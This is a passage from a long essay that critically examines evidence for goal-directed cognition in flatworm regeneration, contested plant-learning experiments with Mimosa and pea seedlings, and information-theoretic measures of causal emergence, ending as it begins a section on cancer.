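None of the flatworm or tadpole experiments identifies a signal that encodes the difference between the current shape and the finished one. Flatworms do, however, keep adding nerve tissue and extra eyes when researchers silence certain genes that help orient cells within a tissue. Stopping therefore depends on a mechanism that can break, whereas a marble stops at the bottom of a bowl without one. But that mechanism may not need a record of the whole animal, since each cell might stop dividing when its neighbours are arranged correctly.

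Hidden-pattern worms also count somewhat against the idea that tissues continually compare the body with a stored target. If the target had two heads, an intact worm would be one head short, yet it doesn't grow the second head until somebody cuts the worm. Levin says such a memory can be latent until needed, much as a thermostat does nothing while its power is off.

But flatworms can also correct their shape without a new injury. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol made fragments of one species regrow heads shaped like those of other species. Levin adds that these heads eventually remodelled back to normal. If the worms were comparing their bodies with a stored target, it would be strange for them to correct the shape of a head but leave a missing one unreplaced for weeks. The foreign shapes may just have been less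 stable than the normal one, and the paper's computer model of cells and physical forces can reproduce those shapes.

McMillen and Levin's best case that tissues compare the body with a stored target comes from salamanders. A tail grafted onto an animal's side slowly turns into a limb, and the cells at its tip become toes though they are still surrounded by tail. McMillen and Levin attribute this to an error that exists only at the level of the whole body. The result shows that distant tissue can affect those cells, but a signal spreading from the animal's side could also convert the graft without any such comparison.

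Two-headed worms are a clearer example of a target that changes while the machinery stays the same. They have normal genes and no drug left in their tissues, and Levin describes such cases as rewriting a setpoint "within standard hardware". But the equation also fits this description, since a drug changes *v* without changing the equation.

The evidence for a stored target would be stronger if researchers could store many different ones, as a person can set a thermostat to many temperatures. Experiments on flatworms have produced a few body plans, including a cross-shaped one with four heads. A stored map would be much more plausible if researchers could choose any point along the body and have a head grow there after every later cut. Deer antlers may come closer to this. When a branched antler is wounded and later shed, the antlers that replace it in later years can grow an extra branch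 at the same place. The scalp or its nerves must keep some trace of where the wound was, which is more information than a two-way switch can hold. But this doesn't show that the growing antler compares itself with a target.

There is also good evidence that tissues can reach a normal form by new means after unfamiliar disturbances, as with the tadpole faces and newt kidneys. A tubule in a newt's kidney is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer cells form a tube of the same width, and when the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube. This is impressive because the tissue can no longer use its usual method of joining several cells, and it meets Fulda's test for plasticity. Still, a local mechanism that controls the tube's width could explain it without a record of the whole kidney.

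### Can the hidden pattern be wrong?

Levin's strongest claim about the hidden-pattern worms is that their voltage pattern represents a body that doesn't exist. An intact worm has one head, so a two-headed pattern can't reflect its present anatomy. Levin calls the pattern a "counterfactual memory" of what the body should be if it is injured later, and compares it to people's ability to imagine other times.

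But many things have a present state that determines what would happen later. A set mousetrap will snap if a mouse touches it, but nobody thinks its spring represents a caught mouse. Levin replies that looking for an encoded target led his group to these discoveries, and that treating development as a system that just settles into certain states would not have done so. That may be true of the hidden-pattern worms, but modelling mechanisms has led to discoveries too. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), also from Levin's laboratory, built a detailed model of the mechanisms that determine which end of a fragment becomes the head. The model explained the results of many interventions, and tests of its predictions showed that the nervous system helps to determine the outcome.

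If the pattern is a representation, it should be possible for it to be wrong. A two-headed pattern in a one-headed worm would be false if it described the worm's present body, but Levin denies that it does. He seems to mean something more like an instruction, which can't be false but may not be carried out. Yet 77% of worms with the hidden pattern regrow one head in plain water, so if the pattern is an instruction to make two heads, it usually fails. Elsewhere in the same paper, Levin says that these worms cannot decide between one head and two. In that case the pattern doesn't specify either outcome, and neither would be a mistake.

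A middle piece cut from a two-headed worm is a better example for Levin. It has no heads and reliably grows two, so whatever guides its growth at least leads to a definite body that does not yet exist. To test whether that body is a standard the tissue can fail to meet, researchers could temporarily block growth at one end, so that the piece forms only one head, and check that its voltage pattern stays the same. They could then remove the block and wait, without cutting the worm again. If the second head grew, the tissue would have corrected a mismatch with the pattern. This result wouldn't satisfy Adams, who also requires a representation to present its object under some aspect, but it would be much better evidence of a stored target than another worm that grows two heads after a cut.

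## Did the evidence for learning in plants hold up?

The most famous claims about learning without neurons concern plants. The ecologist Monica Gagliano led the two best-known experiments. In one, a shrub seemed to learn that a fall was harmless, and in the other, pea seedlings seemed to learn that a breeze signaled light. Other scientists have had about a decade to examine both experiments.

People often conflate three claims about plants. The first is that plants behave, for example by turning toward light, which nobody disputes. The second is that some of this behaviour involves cognition, such as learning. The third is that plants are conscious. The claim that plants have memory, in Lyon's broad sense of keeping information for a time, is also uncontroversial. Some plants flower only after a long cold spell, and in *Associative learning in plants* (2021) the botanist Fatima Cvrčková and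 a colleague describe the known mechanism, in which cold alters chemical marks that control which genes are active. The dispute is over whether plants also show habituation and associative learning.

### Falling without folding

*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves within seconds of a touch or jolt. This may deter grazing animals, but it cuts photosynthesis by up to 40%, so a plant would gain by ignoring harmless jolts. For *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues dropped 56 potted plants 15 cm onto foam, in seven rounds of 60 drops within a day. Half the plants lived in dim light and half in brighter light.

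Leaves started to reopen after the first four to six drops, and later in the day they stopped closing at all. The effect was stronger in dim light, where a plant has more to lose by folding. After the sixth round, Gagliano and colleagues put each plant on a laboratory shaker for five seconds. The leaves folded, so the plants had not lost the ability to move them.

In a 2017 commentary, *Insufficient evidence for habituation in Mimosa pudica*, the psychologist Robert Biegler argued that the plants might have run short of energy rather than habituated. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied in *Plants learn and remember* (2017) that exhausted plants could not have folded when shaken. That rules out complete exhaustion, but a partly exhausted plant might still respond to a stronger stimulus. Gagliano and colleagues had chosen a shake that closed untrained leaves as effectively as a drop did.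 But one drop was already enough to close every leaf, so a much stronger shake would have appeared equally effective.

An older experiment has a similar weakness. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) describes *Mimosa* leaflets that stopped closing for drops of water but still closed for a finger, which may have pressed harder. Researchers could rule this out by running the test in both directions, as the slime mould experiments did with quinine and caffeine. If plants used to being shaken still folded when dropped, and plants used to being dropped still folded when shaken, a difference in strength could not explain both results.

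*Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* describes a neater control for fatigue. Roots turn toward the negative side of an electric field, but the response weakens after about three hours. After 17 hours the experimenters reversed the field without changing its strength, and the roots immediately turned the other way. This rules out general exhaustion, though perhaps not fatigue on one side of the root.

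Gagliano and colleagues also say that the *Mimosa* plants responded to drops again after the shake, which would mean they had been detecting the drops all along. But in the 2014 results, leaves were as open at the end of the drops that followed the shake as they had been before the shake, so the habit of staying open had returned. The shake test therefore supports stimulus specificity but not dishabituation.

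The best argument against fatigue is that the effect seemed to last for a month, and no plant stays tired that long. Gagliano and colleagues moved 13 plants from dim to bright light and another 13 from bright to dim, including five or six controls in each group, and dropped them again 28 days later. However, they measured leaves only at the end of each round of 60 drops, when even an untrained plant would have begun to reopen. The plants now in bright light did about as well as at the end of their first round (P = 0.51). That may still be a sign of memory, because the researchers had expected brighter light to make the plants fold more. The plants now in dim light did better than before, but dim light makes leaves reopen more anyway. The controls received only one drop each, so they couldn't show how much of the improvement was due to memory. That would have required untrained plants that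 had made the same move and then received all 60 drops.

The paper mentions no blinding, and one person measured each plant's leaves before and after the drops. That person's expectations could bias a measurement of how open a leaf is more easily than a count of heads on a worm.

The most recent work with the same apparatus, *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding* (Buti, Checcucci and colleagues, 2025), has not settled the question of fatigue. The team, which included Stefano Mancuso from the 2014 experiment, dropped plants until they stopped folding, which took about ten minutes. The leaves then used light less efficiently than undisturbed leaves. Buti and colleagues suggest that a shortage of ATP, which cells use as fuel, might limit both folding and photosynthesis, but they call this speculative and did not measure ATP. Efficiency was also lower after a single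 drop, so it is a poor guide to whether a plant can still fold. They did no shake test and did not test memory later.

### Peas, fans and blue light

The pea experiment was more ambitious because it tested associative learning. For *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues put 45 seedlings in the dark, each at the base of a Y-shaped tube. Peas grow toward blue light but don't seem to respond to moving air. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew into one arm of the tube for 90 minutes. A blue light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. Some seedlings always had the fan and light on the same arm, and others always on opposite arms. The light sometimes changed sides between sessions.

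On the fourth day, Gagliano and colleagues gave 26 seedlings the fan without the light and gave 19 neither. They placed the fan so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one last lit. All 19 seedlings without the fan grew toward where the light had last been, whereas 17 of the 26 with the fan grew into the arm it predicted. In a second experiment with 83 seedlings, 11 of the 18 trained and tested during their normal daytime also grew into the predicted arm. Seedlings trained partly or wholly at night did not show the effect. Gagliano and colleagues called their results the first unequivocal evidence that plants learn by association.

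The published statistics compare the seedlings that got the fan with the undisturbed ones, and the differences are large (P below 0.003 in each daytime test). But a fan could produce such a difference without any learning if moving air disrupted the plants' response to the last light. The seedlings would then grow into either arm at random, and about half would end up in the "correct" one. Across the three daytime groups, 28 of 44 seedlings did. A fair coin gives at least 28 heads in 44 tosses about 5% of the time, so the evidence that the seedlings did better than chance is much weaker than the P values suggest. An unpaired control would have tested for disruption directly.

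Kasey Markel, a plant biologist at the University of California, Davis, tried to repeat the experiment with more plants. He found no significant effect of the fan (*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, 2020).

| | Gagliano and colleagues (daytime groups) | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm | 31 tested with the fan, 20 without | 61 with, 60 without |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | 13 with, 9 without | 42 with, 40 without |
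| Undisturbed seedlings | All 29 grew toward the last light | Slight tendency toward the last light |
| Difference made by the fan | P below 0.003 in each test | P = 0.34 and 0.39 |
| Scoring | One experimenter judged the plants while the one who had set up the test wrote down the results | An outside observer judged the plants in random order, with the experimenter in another room |

Markel had to leave out about 40% of his plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. He also used a different variety of pea because he could not get the original Australian one. His fans had a listed speed of 10,000 revolutions a minute, twice that of the fans in the original study, although he describes the fan intensity as identical.

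The disagreement centers on the undisturbed seedlings. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues point out that a plant must respond reliably to light before it can learn that something else predicts light. Pavlov's training similarly depended on dogs that already salivated at food. They suggest that stray light had interfered with the responses of Markel's plants, which stood close together in a small cabinet, whereas their own stood about 20 cm apart in a dark room.

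Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, concedes that his closer spacing let in more background light. But he thinks the original result, that every undisturbed seedling followed the last light, is the surprising one. Most experiments on growth toward light use several hours of light from one side. In thale cress, a standard laboratory plant, bending has barely begun after an hour. The peas had only an hour of light at a time, mostly from above, after earlier sessions with light from the other arm. Many hours then passed before they entered an arm.

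Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's experiment could not have detected much learning if his plants did not follow the light. But their original result depends on the same response, so his failure to reproduce that response is a problem for them too. Cvrčková and her colleague suggest that the lamps may explain why his plants responded differently, because one laboratory raised its seedlings under white fluorescent tubes and the other under red and blue LEDs, and the colour of light affects how plants develop. They add that if learning disappears whenever growing conditions change a little, it may not matter much to plants in the wild.

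Even researchers sympathetic to plant cognition no longer think this set-up can settle whether plants learn. A group that included Paco Calvo, a philosopher of science at the University of Murcia, tried to repeat the experiment and ran into 11 problems, ranging from germinating the seeds to designing the apparatus, according to MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants*. One is that the tubes are opaque, so nobody can see whether a seedling found in the left arm grew straight there or swung back and forth before catching on one side. The University of Murcia says opaque mazes make it impossible to either accept or reject the claim that the plants learned. It plans to use the original team's seeds and method, film the plants, and publish the analysis plan in advance.

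As of October 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published a successful repeat of the pea experiment. Newer studies make different claims. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that tomato plants formed an association between ultrasound and drought, and presents this as confirming Gagliano's work. But its evidence is gene activity in tomatoes, whereas the pea experiment measured the direction of growth. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave *Mimosa* two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark hours before a day with light than before a day without it. Vishton and Bartosh also varied the length of the days to see whether the plants were tracking the number of light periods or only the time. This result also needs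 an independent repeat.

### A plastic vine, an eclipse and the wood wide web

*Boquila trifoliolata*, a South American climbing vine, often has leaves that resemble those of its host. Nobody knows how it does this. White and Yamashita (2022), in *Boquila trifoliolata mimics leaves of an artificial plastic host plant*, put vines beneath a plastic plant and reported that leaves near it took on a shape closer to that of the plastic leaves. They suggested that the vine can see. A plastic plant can't pass on genes, microbes or scents, so a sound result would rule out explanations that rely on them. Critics objected that the comparison leaves grew lower on the same vines, where age and light could also have changed their shape. A stronger test would place different vines near plastic leaves of different shapes, and whoever measured the vines' leaves would not know which shape each vine had been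 near.

There is even less evidence for the claim that trees anticipated an eclipse. In *Bioelectrical synchronization of Picea abies during a solar eclipse* (2025), Chiolerio, Gagliano and colleagues recorded electrical activity in three living spruces and several stumps in the Italian Dolomites during a partial eclipse in 2022. The signals became more synchronised hours before the eclipse, especially in the older trees, and the researchers concluded that the trees had anticipated it. Ariel Novoplansky and Hezi Yizhaq replied in *Eclipse of reason* (2026) that a thunderstorm was a more likely cause, and that the eclipse dimmed the sunlight by only about a tenth, less than passing clouds do. With three living trees and one eclipse, it would be hard to distinguish anticipation from a response to something else that happened that day.

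These are single experiments, but Karst, Jones and Hoeksema (2023) reviewed a whole literature, on the fungi that can link the roots of neighbouring trees. Popular books describe these links as a network through which trees feed and warn one another. In *Positive citation bias and overinterpreted results lead to misinformation on common mycorrhizal networks in forests*, they checked three common claims against field studies. They found too little evidence that such networks are widespread in forests, or that seedlings grow better because of resources that reach them this way. They found no peer-reviewed evidence that mature trees favour their own offspring through the network. They also examined how later papers cited the field studies, and found that unsupported statements had doubled in 25 years. Jones had co-written one of the founding studies in 1997, so the criticism came from within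 the field.

Something similar may be happening to the *Mimosa* experiment. *Plants have two minds as we do* describes it as "proving the long-term memory in plants", and the abstract of *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli* (2021) says earlier work had demonstrated long-term memory in the species. Neither mentions that the month-long test lacked the most important control.

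### Are plants conscious?

Plant scientists had reason to be wary before any of these experiments. *Plant cognition after Darwin* traces much of their suspicion to *The Secret Life of Plants*, a 1970s bestseller that claimed plants could read minds and preferred Beethoven. Yet plant behaviour had once been an ordinary subject in psychology, and comparative psychology textbooks covered it until about 1935 (Young, 2020, *Plant "cognition" deserves greater attention in comparative psychology, paper argues*).

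The botanist Lincoln Taiz, among the firmest critics, told Mongabay (2019) in *are plants conscious the debate rages on* that the likelihood of plant consciousness is "effectively nil". In Discover's *A String of Unusual Experiments Claim to Show Plants Can Think*, he objects to researchers who first compared plant cells to neurons and later attributed feelings to plants. He and the biologist Jon Mallatt think consciousness requires a degree of complexity that only some animals' brains have reached.

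In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Taiz and colleagues also argue that even a perfect repeat of the pea result would not show that peas feel anything. The experiment tested classical conditioning, and people can acquire simple conditioned responses without being aware of it. In operant learning, an animal changes what it does because of the consequences. Mallatt and colleagues regard advanced forms of operant learning as a better sign of feeling, and they think plants lack them.

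Calvo and the philosopher Miguel Segundo-Ortin defend a more modest position than the one many of their critics attack. In *Plant sentience? Between romanticism and denial* (2023), they argue that scientists should investigate sentience in plants as rigorously as they do in animals, but they don't claim to have shown that plants are sentient. They say sceptics underestimate the electrical signalling inside plants and wrongly assume that plant behaviour is rigid. If consciousness is defined as requiring a brain, no finding about plants could count as evidence that plants are conscious.

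That complaint about definitions is fair, but Mallatt and Taiz can reply that a brain is the only thing we know to be associated with consciousness, so the burden of proof is on those who would extend consciousness to organisms without brains. The behavioural evidence does not meet that burden. Other evidence is that anaesthetics affect plants much as they affect fish, but anaesthetics act on cell membranes and ion channels, which plants have whether or not they feel anything.

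Whether plants have cognition is easier to answer, though the question is partly about words. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* gives the example of a wounded thale cress plant, in which waves of calcium spread from the wound and switch on defences in distant leaves. Nobody seriously doubts that this happens, and the dispute is over whether to call it cognitive information processing or sophisticated physiology. The pea experiment raises a factual question instead, and better experiments could show whether a pea learns that a fan predicts light.

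### What this means for cells and tissues

None of this directly weakens the evidence from *Stentor* or two-headed flatworms. The largest *Stentor* experiment tested far more cells than Gagliano tested plants, and a second head on a flatworm is easy to see. Gagliano and colleagues suggested in 2014, citing work by Levin, that stable voltage differences between cells might store a plant's memories. If the *Mimosa* result was fatigue, Levin's idea would lose a possible application, but his evidence from worms would be unaffected.

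The problems with the plant evidence weaken a broader argument for basal cognition. If peas, amoebae and slime moulds all learn, it is easier to believe that all living things learn, and that our own cells probably do too. Gagliano and colleagues similarly proposed in 2016 that associative learning is a mechanism shared by all organisms. Without the pea results, the argument rests mainly on single-celled organisms, in which conditioning is also unproven.

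The pea dispute also suggests how to check Levin's claims about tissues. Markel asked Gagliano for the model of her lights and got no answer, and the lamps are still in dispute years later. A laboratory that repeats Levin's octanol experiment should therefore get its worms and protocol from his group. It should first confirm that untreated fragments regrow normally and that octanol blocks their gap junctions, so that a failure to replicate his result would be informative. Somebody who doesn't know which worms had the drug should then count the heads. Counting blind matters most for the normal-looking worms, because the claim that they carry a hidden pattern depends on how many of them grow a second head after another cut.

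## Can information theory show that a tissue acts as one agent?

Even if other laboratories repeated Levin's octanol experiment and also got two-headed worms, they wouldn't know whether the tissue had acted as a single agent or each cell had only responded to its neighbours. Levin and several colleagues have looked for an answer in information theory, the mathematics of how much one event reveals about another. They take it as evidence that a whole system is an agent in its own right if its state determines or predicts what happens next better than the states of its parts do.

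### More information from fewer states

A coarse-graining is a description that lumps detailed states together. Temperature is an example, because many different arrangements of the molecules in a room have the same temperature. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) claimed that a coarse description can be more informative than the detailed one it summarises. Erik Hoel now works at the same research centre at Tufts as Levin.

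Their measure is called effective information (EI). Imagine that an experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and watches what it does next. EI is the amount of information that the chosen state, *C*, gives about the next state, *E*:

EI = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E* | *C*)

*H*(*E*) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know what the experimenter chose, and *H*(*E* | *C*) is the average uncertainty for someone who does. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A system shows causal emergence when some coarse-graining of it has a higher EI than the detailed description.

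In one system with four states, each of the first three leads with equal probability to any of those three, including itself, and the fourth always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses all four equally often, all four are equally likely to come next, so *H*(*E*) is 2 bits. Knowing that the experimenter chose one of the first three still leaves three possible next states, which is log₂3, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while knowing that it was the fourth leaves none. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

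If the first three states are grouped into one, the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. *H*(*E*) is then 1 bit, and no uncertainty remains once the experimenter's choice is known, so EI is also 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than with the original four states.

The gain comes from a change in how often the experimenter chooses each group. In both descriptions, the present state reveals only whether the system will next be in the wandering group or in the fourth state. In the detailed description, the experimenter puts the system in the wandering group three times out of four, because that group has three of the four states, and the present state then gives about 0.81 bits of information about the next. In the coarse description, she chooses each group half the time, which raises the figure to 1 bit. If she kept the original proportions after grouping the states, EI would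 be about 0.81 bits in both descriptions. In general, grouping states cannot add information if the proportions stay the same.

So the result depends on a distribution that the experimenter chooses, much as *K* depends on a baseline. A real tissue might spend nearly all its time in one state and never enter most of the others. Hoel argues that causation isn't about how often things happen. In his blog post *A primer on causal emergence*, he points out that sales of swimwear in June could predict sales of air conditioners in July, though neither causes the other. He says that finding causes requires intervening, and that treating every option equally keeps the result from depending on how often the system normally enters each state. He also thinks it would be absurd to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to have the experimenter choose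 the two groups equally often, but a weaker reason to think that the coarse description contains something the detailed one lacks.

The choice of grouping is also a problem. Suppose a system has three states. When it is in either of the first two, it stays there 70% of the time and otherwise switches to the other, and when it is in the third, it never leaves. The detailed EI is 0.997 bits, and lumping the first two states gives 1 bit, so the lumped description scores higher. But these two states behave rather differently, and anyone who wanted the system to end up in the first would need to tell them apart. If the system stayed in each of them 72% of the time, the detailed EI would be 1.01 bits, and keeping them separate would score higher. It seems odd that so small a change should determine whether a higher level exists.

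Finding the best grouping is also a problem. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140. Ten genes that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states, and nobody could check every grouping. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the field, lists the need to choose a coarse-graining strategy beforehand as a limitation of Hoel's theory. A biologist who groups cells into organs before calculating EI has already made some of the decisions that the calculation was supposed to inform.

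### Two later versions

Hoel has since revised the theory. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, a paper that first appeared as a preprint in 2025, starts from a different way of writing EI for a system with *n* states:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂*n*

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor and 0 if every successor is equally likely. Degeneracy is 1 if every state leads to the same result and 0 if the results are spread evenly. In the four-state system, determinism is 0.41 and degeneracy is 0, so EI is 0.41 × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits. After the grouping, determinism is 1 and degeneracy is still 0, so EI is 1 × 1 = 1 bit.

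The revised theory drops log₂*n*, the part that depends on size. The four-state system then goes from 0.41 to 1, a gain of 0.59. Hoel now follows a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score, rather than looking for a single best scale. He calls a system more complex if the gains are spread over many steps. He calculates 2.56 bits of this complexity for an eight-state system with structure at intermediate scales, and 1.67 bits for an otherwise similar system without it. This approach should suit biology, where cells, tissues and organs might all make a difference. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends it from one path to all the scales of a system.

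The revision answers some of the objections. Hoel concedes that the original theory could exclude a detailed description even when the states it lumped together behaved differently. In the new theory, the coarse scale adds to the detailed one instead of replacing it. He also says that causal emergence no longer requires weighting all states equally, because it appears even when states are weighted by how often the system visits them. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) reports causal emergence with more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, of which EI was the most conservative.

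But the gain in the revised theory also has a simple source. If the experimenter keeps the same proportions before and after grouping the four states, both descriptions contain 0.81 bits. The revised score divides this by the most information each description could contain, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The score therefore rises from 0.41 to 0.81 although the amount of information hasn't changed. The other measures rise for a related reason. Coarse outcomes are easier to predict, just as a forecaster who says only whether it will rain will be right more often than one who gives the rainfall in millimetres.

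Hoel would answer that we often want to explain the coarse outcome. If a thermostat reads 20°C, the exact positions of the molecules in the room explain the reading poorly, because countless other positions would have produced the same one. The temperature explains it better, because a different temperature would have produced a different reading. He seems right about this, but it makes the best scale depend on what someone wants to explain. Someone who asked why one particular molecule hit the wall would need the details.

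The other version in use involves no coarse-graining. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) write for experimenters who have recorded every relevant part of a system but have no theory of how it works. They ask how much information about the system's future is available from the whole but not from any part alone. This information can be about what a single part will do, which they call downward causation, or about the future of the whole but not of any part, which they call causal decoupling.

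Two coins show how decoupling works. At each step, someone tosses the first coin, then places the second so that the number of heads stays odd or stays even. A person who sees only one coin learns nothing about the next step, while a person who sees both learns whether the next number of heads will be odd or even. That is 1 bit of information if the starting positions were random, but it isn't enough to predict either coin.

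Rosas and colleagues say that when their measure is applied to observational data, "causality" means the ability to predict. That makes the measure far easier to use on living tissue, since nobody can set thousands of cells to every possible state. But it also means the measure can't distinguish causes from coincidences, which is why Hoel objects to it.

### Genes, proteins and frog skin

The broadest application to biology uses Hoel's original measure. Klein and colleagues, including Hoel and Levin, analysed networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species, with over eight million interactions in total. According to *Emergence*, causal emergence was generally greater in many-celled organisms than in single-celled ones. This is what one would expect if evolution had built larger wholes out of cells. But a list of which proteins interact doesn't specify what a cell will do next,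 so the researchers had to model something moving at random from protein to protein. The result describes how the network is organised rather than anything a tissue does. Biologists have also studied some species more thoroughly than others, which could affect the comparison.

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, tested whether learning changes a network's causal emergence. They trained computer models of 29 gene networks, based on experimental data, by pairing two stimuli, as in earlier simulations from Levin's group. Training increased the networks' causal emergence. The changes fell into five patterns, which matched biological categories better than the usual ways of classifying networks. Pigozzi and colleagues conclude that learning can "reify the existence of an agent emerging over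 its parts". The paper discloses that Levin receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to use the basal cognition of molecular networks in medicine.

This kind of rise may be part of what it means to learn an association. In the simple circuit from the discussion of single cells, a chemical *U* always switches on the response, and a neutral chemical *N* does so only after training. Suppose each chemical is present half the time, independently of the other. Before training, *U* alone determines the response, so *N* adds no information. After training, either chemical is enough to switch it on. *U* and *N* together then give 0.81 bits of information about the response, which is 0.19 bits more than the sum of the 0.31 bits that each gives separately. The circuit has become more integrated because its response now depends on both chemicals, but nobody would say that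 a new agent had appeared.

This can't be the full explanation of what happened in the 29 networks. The simple circuit would lose its gain in causal emergence if someone switched off its memory gene, but *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, reports that trained networks keep their gains after their memories are erased. Levin might take this result to mean that experience permanently strengthens the whole. But it also means that a high score doesn't show that a network still remembers anything, which makes it harder to say what the score measures.

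Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, explain how they calculate the measure when they apply it to artificial neural networks. They split the system into two halves and average the activity within each half. They then compare how well the halves predict the future separately with how well they predict it together. To make this manageable, they assume that activity follows a bell curve, in which case the information shared by two variables depends only on the correlation between them, *ρ*:

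*I* = −½ ln(1 − *ρ*²)

A low score from this shortcut doesn't show that a system lacks emergence. In the two-coin example, neither coin's position correlates with anything at the next step, so every *ρ* is zero and the formula would detect no information, even though the coins are about as pure a case of emergence as one could construct. The shortcut can detect other kinds of emergence.

Pigozzi and Levin trained their networks by trial and error on six tasks, from balancing a pole to surviving in a simplified version of Minecraft. A network's score early in training predicted how much reward it would eventually earn, which gives some support to the idea that the score tracks something useful about learning. But every network was trained to earn a reward, so the result concerns how well they learned rather than which systems have goals. Pigozzi and Levin describe the score as a measure of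 "selfhood" or integration and don't treat it as a sign of consciousness, although it is lower in patients with brain injuries.

Recordings from real tissue matter more than simulations of genes, which differ greatly from a regenerating leg. In *Revealing non-trivial information structures in aneural biological tissues via functional connectivity*, Blackiston, Dromiack and colleagues (2025) recorded calcium signals in frog skin tissue and analyzed them with a method that neuroscientists use on brain scans, linking cells whose signals shared information. The network had more structure than chance would produce. In 2024, Varley and colleagues had also reported network structure in the activity of non-neural frog tissue.

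These results make it hard to regard skin as a collection of cells that behave independently, but they don't establish that the cells coordinate, because the activity of two cells can be statistically linked even if no signal passes between them. The street lamps in a town come on at about the same time, so a recording of them would show a dense network of links, but each lamp is only responding to the dusk. A chemical spreading through a piece of skin could link the activity of its cells in the same way. To rule this out, experimenters could block the gap junctions between cells and see whether the links disappear, or stimulate one cell and see whether the cells linked to it respond.

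### From an informative whole to a goal

If better recordings show that a tissue's overall state predicts its future better than the states of its cells do, it would be reasonable to call the tissue an integrated system. That wouldn't be enough to show that it has a goal, because plenty of integrated systems have none. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses gases as a typical example of causal emergence, because pressure and temperature obey exact laws while the molecules collide at random. Quanta Magazine's *A theory of reality as more than the sum of its parts* (2017) reports that researchers think crystals and waves might qualify too.

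Levin, who thinks that cognition comes in degrees, could accept this and place a gas near the bottom of the scale. But then gases would have to score lower than tissues on the measure, and there is no reason to think they would, because a gas in a sealed box follows its large-scale laws more reliably than almost anything in biology.

A more basic problem is that EI is low for the behaviour that made people think of goals. If a tissue always regrows the same body, whatever piece it starts from, then every starting state leads to the same result, so degeneracy is 1 and EI is 0. Grouping the starting states doesn't raise EI, because every group also leads to that result. A perfect thermostat with a fixed setting would also score 0, if we look only at how the starting temperature affects the final one.

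The score improves if the target can change. If the thermostat has a dial with two settings, low and high, the room ends up cold on the low setting and warm on the high one, whether it started cold or warm. We can compare this with a marble in a bowl with two dips, which can be at the bottom of either dip or partway up its side.

| Thermostat with a dial | Marble in a bowl with two dips | Next state |
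|---|---|---|
| Low setting, cold room | Bottom of the left dip | The same |
| Low setting, warm room | Side of the left dip | The state in the row above |
| High setting, warm room | Bottom of the right dip | The same |
| High setting, cold room | Side of the right dip | The state in the row above |

Both systems have an EI of 1 bit. In Hoel's revised theory, grouping the states by dial setting or by dip raises the score from 0.5 to 1. The two systems move between states in exactly the same way, so no measure based only on these movements could show which one has a setpoint. Someone would have to look inside for a sensor to find out, and the same is true of two-headed flatworms.

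The flatworm results allow a rough test if we assume that, after a cut in plain water, ordinary worms stay ordinary, two-headed worms stay two-headed, and worms with the hidden pattern grow two heads 23% of the time and otherwise keep the hidden pattern. These three states give an EI of 1.30 bits. Grouping the worms by number of heads reduces it to 0.73 bits, because ordinary and hidden-pattern worms look alike but have different odds of growing two heads. In the revised theory, the same grouping reduces the score from 0.82 to 0.73. The highest score, 1, goes to a grouping that puts hidden-pattern worms with two-headed ones. This makes biological sense because it separates worms that the drug altered from worms that it didn't, but it leaves out the number of heads, which is what the tissue's goal was supposed to be about.

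Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that Hoel's theory supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what we can know about a system, and he connects it to Dennett's real patterns. That fits the observer-relative reading of goals quite well, because it helps explain why an experimenter might do better by working with a tissue's overall voltage than with its individual ion channels. It doesn't support the literal reading, because a pattern such as the pressure of a gas can be real without being a goal.

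Information measures might still help Levin's case indirectly. If researchers recorded the voltages of many flatworms before cutting them, they could search for the grouping of voltages that best predicts how many heads each worm grows. This might reveal where the tissue stores the pattern and how detailed that pattern is.

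## Is cancer a failure of cells to follow the body's goals?

In a healthy adult, new cells appear at about the rate that old ones die. In cancer, some cells keep dividing, invade the tissue around them and may spread to other organs. Michael Levin thinks this happens because the cells' goals have shrunk. In his 2019 paper on the boundaries of the self, he argues that a normal cell, connected to its neighbours by gap junctions, works to maintain a whole organ. If the junctions close, the cell can't detect what is happening elsewhere and treats the rest of the body as an environment to exploit. Its cognitive light cone shrinks in space to a single cell, and in time from the decades over which a body maintains itself to the year or so in which a tumour may kill it.

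Levin adds that cancer cells are no more selfish than normal ones, because both work only for themselves, but a normal cell's self includes the body.

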